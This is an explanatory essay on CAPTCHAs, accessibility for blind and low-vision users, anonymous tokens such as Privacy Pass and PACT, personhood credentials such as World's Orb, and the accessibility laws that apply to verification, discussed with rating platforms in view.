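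Oommen and Sharma analysed 219 Reddit posts and interviewed 16 blind or low-vision people about identity checks. Some visitors to government offices faced inaccessible kiosks or had to say their Social Security numbers aloud. Others relied on someone else to complete the online check, which meant sharing private information. But more of the posts concerned impersonation and fraud (91) than inaccessible verification (34). Disabled people need protection from impostors as well as a way to pass the checks.

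Redesigning the original task is often the cheapest improvement. Bigham and Cavender's new audio controls, for example, raised blind people's success rate by more than 25 percentage points without making the recordings easier for software to solve. Properly labelled buttons and flexible time limits take some time to develop and test, but nobody has to register as disabled to use them.

Sites can also remove some tests. W3C suggests limiting how much new accounts can do, so that they are of little use to a bot operator. A voting site could accept a few votes a day from people who have not passed a CAPTCHA. Sites can also use proof of work, in which the visitor's device solves a calculation that takes a few seconds but becomes expensive for someone running thousands of bots. The user doesn't have to do anything, though people with old phones wait longer.

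### How far fraudsters exploit accessible routes

The main objection to these measures is that fraudsters can use them too. If a platform relaxes its checks for anyone who claims to be disabled, fraudsters will claim to be. YouGov's experience with relaxed standards for people under 30 shows how badly false answers can then distort a group's results.

Audio CAPTCHAs are the clearest evidence that an accessible option can weaken security. W3C describes a University of Maryland study in which software solved 90% of Google's audio challenges using Google's own speech recognition. hCaptcha (2021) argued that audio offered minimal security, and said Google responded by disabling it when a user or network looked suspicious.

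The Maryland study shows what an attacker could do, but not how often attackers use the accessible route. hCaptcha says it limits abuse of its cookie by looking for fraudulent email addresses and unusual patterns of use, but it gives no abuse figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether many cheats use the route or whether these defences work.

An accessible route weakens a site only if it is easier to exploit than the main one, and the main one is often weak already. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a program that passes every reCAPTCHA v2 challenge in no more attempts than a person needs. By 2010, people were solving CAPTCHAs for as little as one dollar per thousand. The Luxembourg government's page *CAPTCHA, when security takes precedence over accessibility* (accessibilite.public.lu, 2025) reports that some blind users use language models to solve CAPTCHAs, with a high success rate.

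Still, an easy alternative test could undermine a stronger one. hCaptcha's example of a text question is "What object can give the time?", which any current chatbot can answer. A platform can reduce the risk by limiting how much each account may do after using the alternative. It can also offer everyone the same choice of tests, so that nobody gains by pretending to be disabled.

Publishing every rule would also help cheats, as Zhang and colleagues found when they studied AI agents. But an operator can publish its error rates, the general kinds of behaviour it checks and how to appeal, while keeping the exact signals and cut-offs private. An outside auditor can check the error rates without revealing how the filter works.

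### Privacy Pass and other tokens

Privacy Pass lets a person pass one check and then skip others without revealing who they are. It works as follows:

1. The visitor passes a check accepted by a trusted service, called the issuer.
2. The browser creates a random number for each token, disguises it and sends it to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs the disguised number, and the browser removes the disguise. This leaves a valid signature on the original number.
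4. When another site asks for proof, the browser hands over a token, and the site checks the signature.

One version uses RSA, a common signature method. The browser turns the random number into a value *h* and sends *h* × *r*^*e*, where *r* is a second random number and *e* is public. The issuer raises this to its secret power *d*. In RSA's arithmetic, *r*^(*ed*) equals *r*, so the result is *h*^*d* × *r*. The browser divides by *r* to get the signature, *h*^*d*. The issuer has never seen this value, so it cannot recognise the token later, even with the site's help.

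Tokens could help people on shared IP addresses, because a site can judge the token instead of the address. What a token proves depends on the initial check, which was a CAPTCHA in the original system. People who find CAPTCHAs difficult have to solve fewer of them, but people who cannot solve them get no tokens.

Apple has issued its own version since 2022. According to the blog Educated Guesswork, Apple checks that the visitor has genuine Apple hardware and an iCloud account in good standing. This takes no effort from the user, but people with other devices get no token. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, criticises systems that certify a device. It argues that Google's similar proposal, abandoned in 2023, would have let websites decide which software people could use. That could have been a problem especially for people who depend on an uncommon browser.

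In June 2026, Cloudflare announced a different approach, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A site with good reason to think a user is a person would issue anonymous tokens, which the user's browser could present to other sites. PACT was not yet live at the end of July (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*). Porcelli says PACT relies on things such as an account, a subscription or a phone number. People with few long-standing accounts could therefore find tokens harder to get, and fraudsters can buy phone numbers as easily as anyone else.

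### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) set two requirements in *Personhood credentials*. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and a person must appear under a different pseudonym at each service, so that nobody can link their activity across services, even if the services and the issuer cooperate.

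A voting site could use such a credential instead of capping votes per address. If 500 people share one address, each could cast 20 votes, and a cheat would still get only 20. But a credential does not show that its holder read the answers or chose between them without AI. A rating platform would still need other checks for carelessness, and those would sometimes be wrong.

Credentials could also make a mistaken ban more damaging. They are partly meant to stop banned users from returning under a new name, so a wrongly banned person could not return either unless the service offered an appeal. Adler and colleagues recommend service rules that people can find and understand in advance, and fallback processes that are not too demanding.

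World, a company-run project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, runs the largest iris-based scheme. Its Orb device photographs a person's face and eyes to confirm that they have not registered before. Torpey (2026) reported in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that World's service for proving that Zoom participants are human became available to Zoom's business customers in October 2026. The project's app is available in more than 150 countries, but users must still visit an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

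By World's own count, about 18 million people have had their eyes scanned by an Orb, or roughly 0.2% of the world's population. A platform that accepted only this proof would exclude nearly everyone at first. Later, it would still exclude anyone who lived far from an Orb, objected to the scan or had eyes the device could not read. W3C notes that EU standards and US regulations for public purchasing do not accept a system that relies on a single biometric, because some people lack the characteristic it measures.

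Document-based schemes avoid the eye scan, but Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that around 850 million people have no official identification. Refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential, and people who change countries need one that stays valid when they move. Adler and colleagues therefore favour several issuers that use different kinds of proof. They also say credentials are less likely to exclude people if services require them only for extra features.

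The EU may soon provide a widely available basis for such credentials. Each member state must offer residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. Porcelli proposes that people use this wallet to prove their identity to one issuer, which would return a limited number of anonymous tokens. Websites would see only the tokens. Nobody has deployed this system, and one person could currently exceed the limit because the wallet design lets them create several pseudonyms for the same issuer.

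People could also sell their tokens. Users of Idena, an earlier scheme, rented out their credentials. Porcelli's system would limit how many tokens each person had to sell, but a site could not distinguish a rented token from one its owner was using.

### What accessibility law requires

Many accessibility laws rely on W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). Version 2.2 added a rule called Accessible Authentication (Minimum), which applies to every step of logging in. If a step requires a mental task, such as solving a puzzle or remembering a password, the site must offer another method or help with the task. Recognising objects in pictures is exempt, although a picture CAPTCHA still needs a non-visual alternative. A stricter, optional rule removes the exemption. Neither rule covers a CAPTCHA that appears before a survey or vote that doesn't require a login.

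In September 2025, the Luxembourg government expected the next version of the European standard EN 301 549, due in 2026, to include the WCAG 2.2 minimum rule. Public-sector websites and apps would then have to comply. Many already have work to do on their CAPTCHAs. Of 821 public websites in Luxembourg, 101 used a CAPTCHA, and 53 of those used a version of reCAPTCHA that could ask users to recognise objects.

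Some private companies have duties too, because a Luxembourg law has required many products and services to be accessible since June 28, 2025. According to government guidance, which is not a court decision, an inaccessible CAPTCHA on a contact form could expose a public or private organisation to sanctions.

It is less clear whether such laws apply to rating platforms. The Luxembourg law implements the European Accessibility Act, which covers listed services such as online shopping, banking and electronic communications. Recruiting people to rate AI answers is not on the list, though part of a platform might count as a listed service. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act bars discrimination by employers and by businesses open to the public. But its employment rules generally do not protect independent contractors, which many raters are, and courts disagree about when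 it applies to businesses that exist only online.

A platform could follow every WCAG rule and still wrongly exclude disabled people, because the guidelines cover what people see, hear and operate on a page, not how a company later scores their answers. For example, it could discard every dictated response submitted through an accessible form. The GDPR gives people some protection against decisions made entirely by software if the effects are legal or similarly significant, including a right to ask for human review. That might help someone whose account a platform has closed, but probably not someone whose answer a filter has silently deleted.
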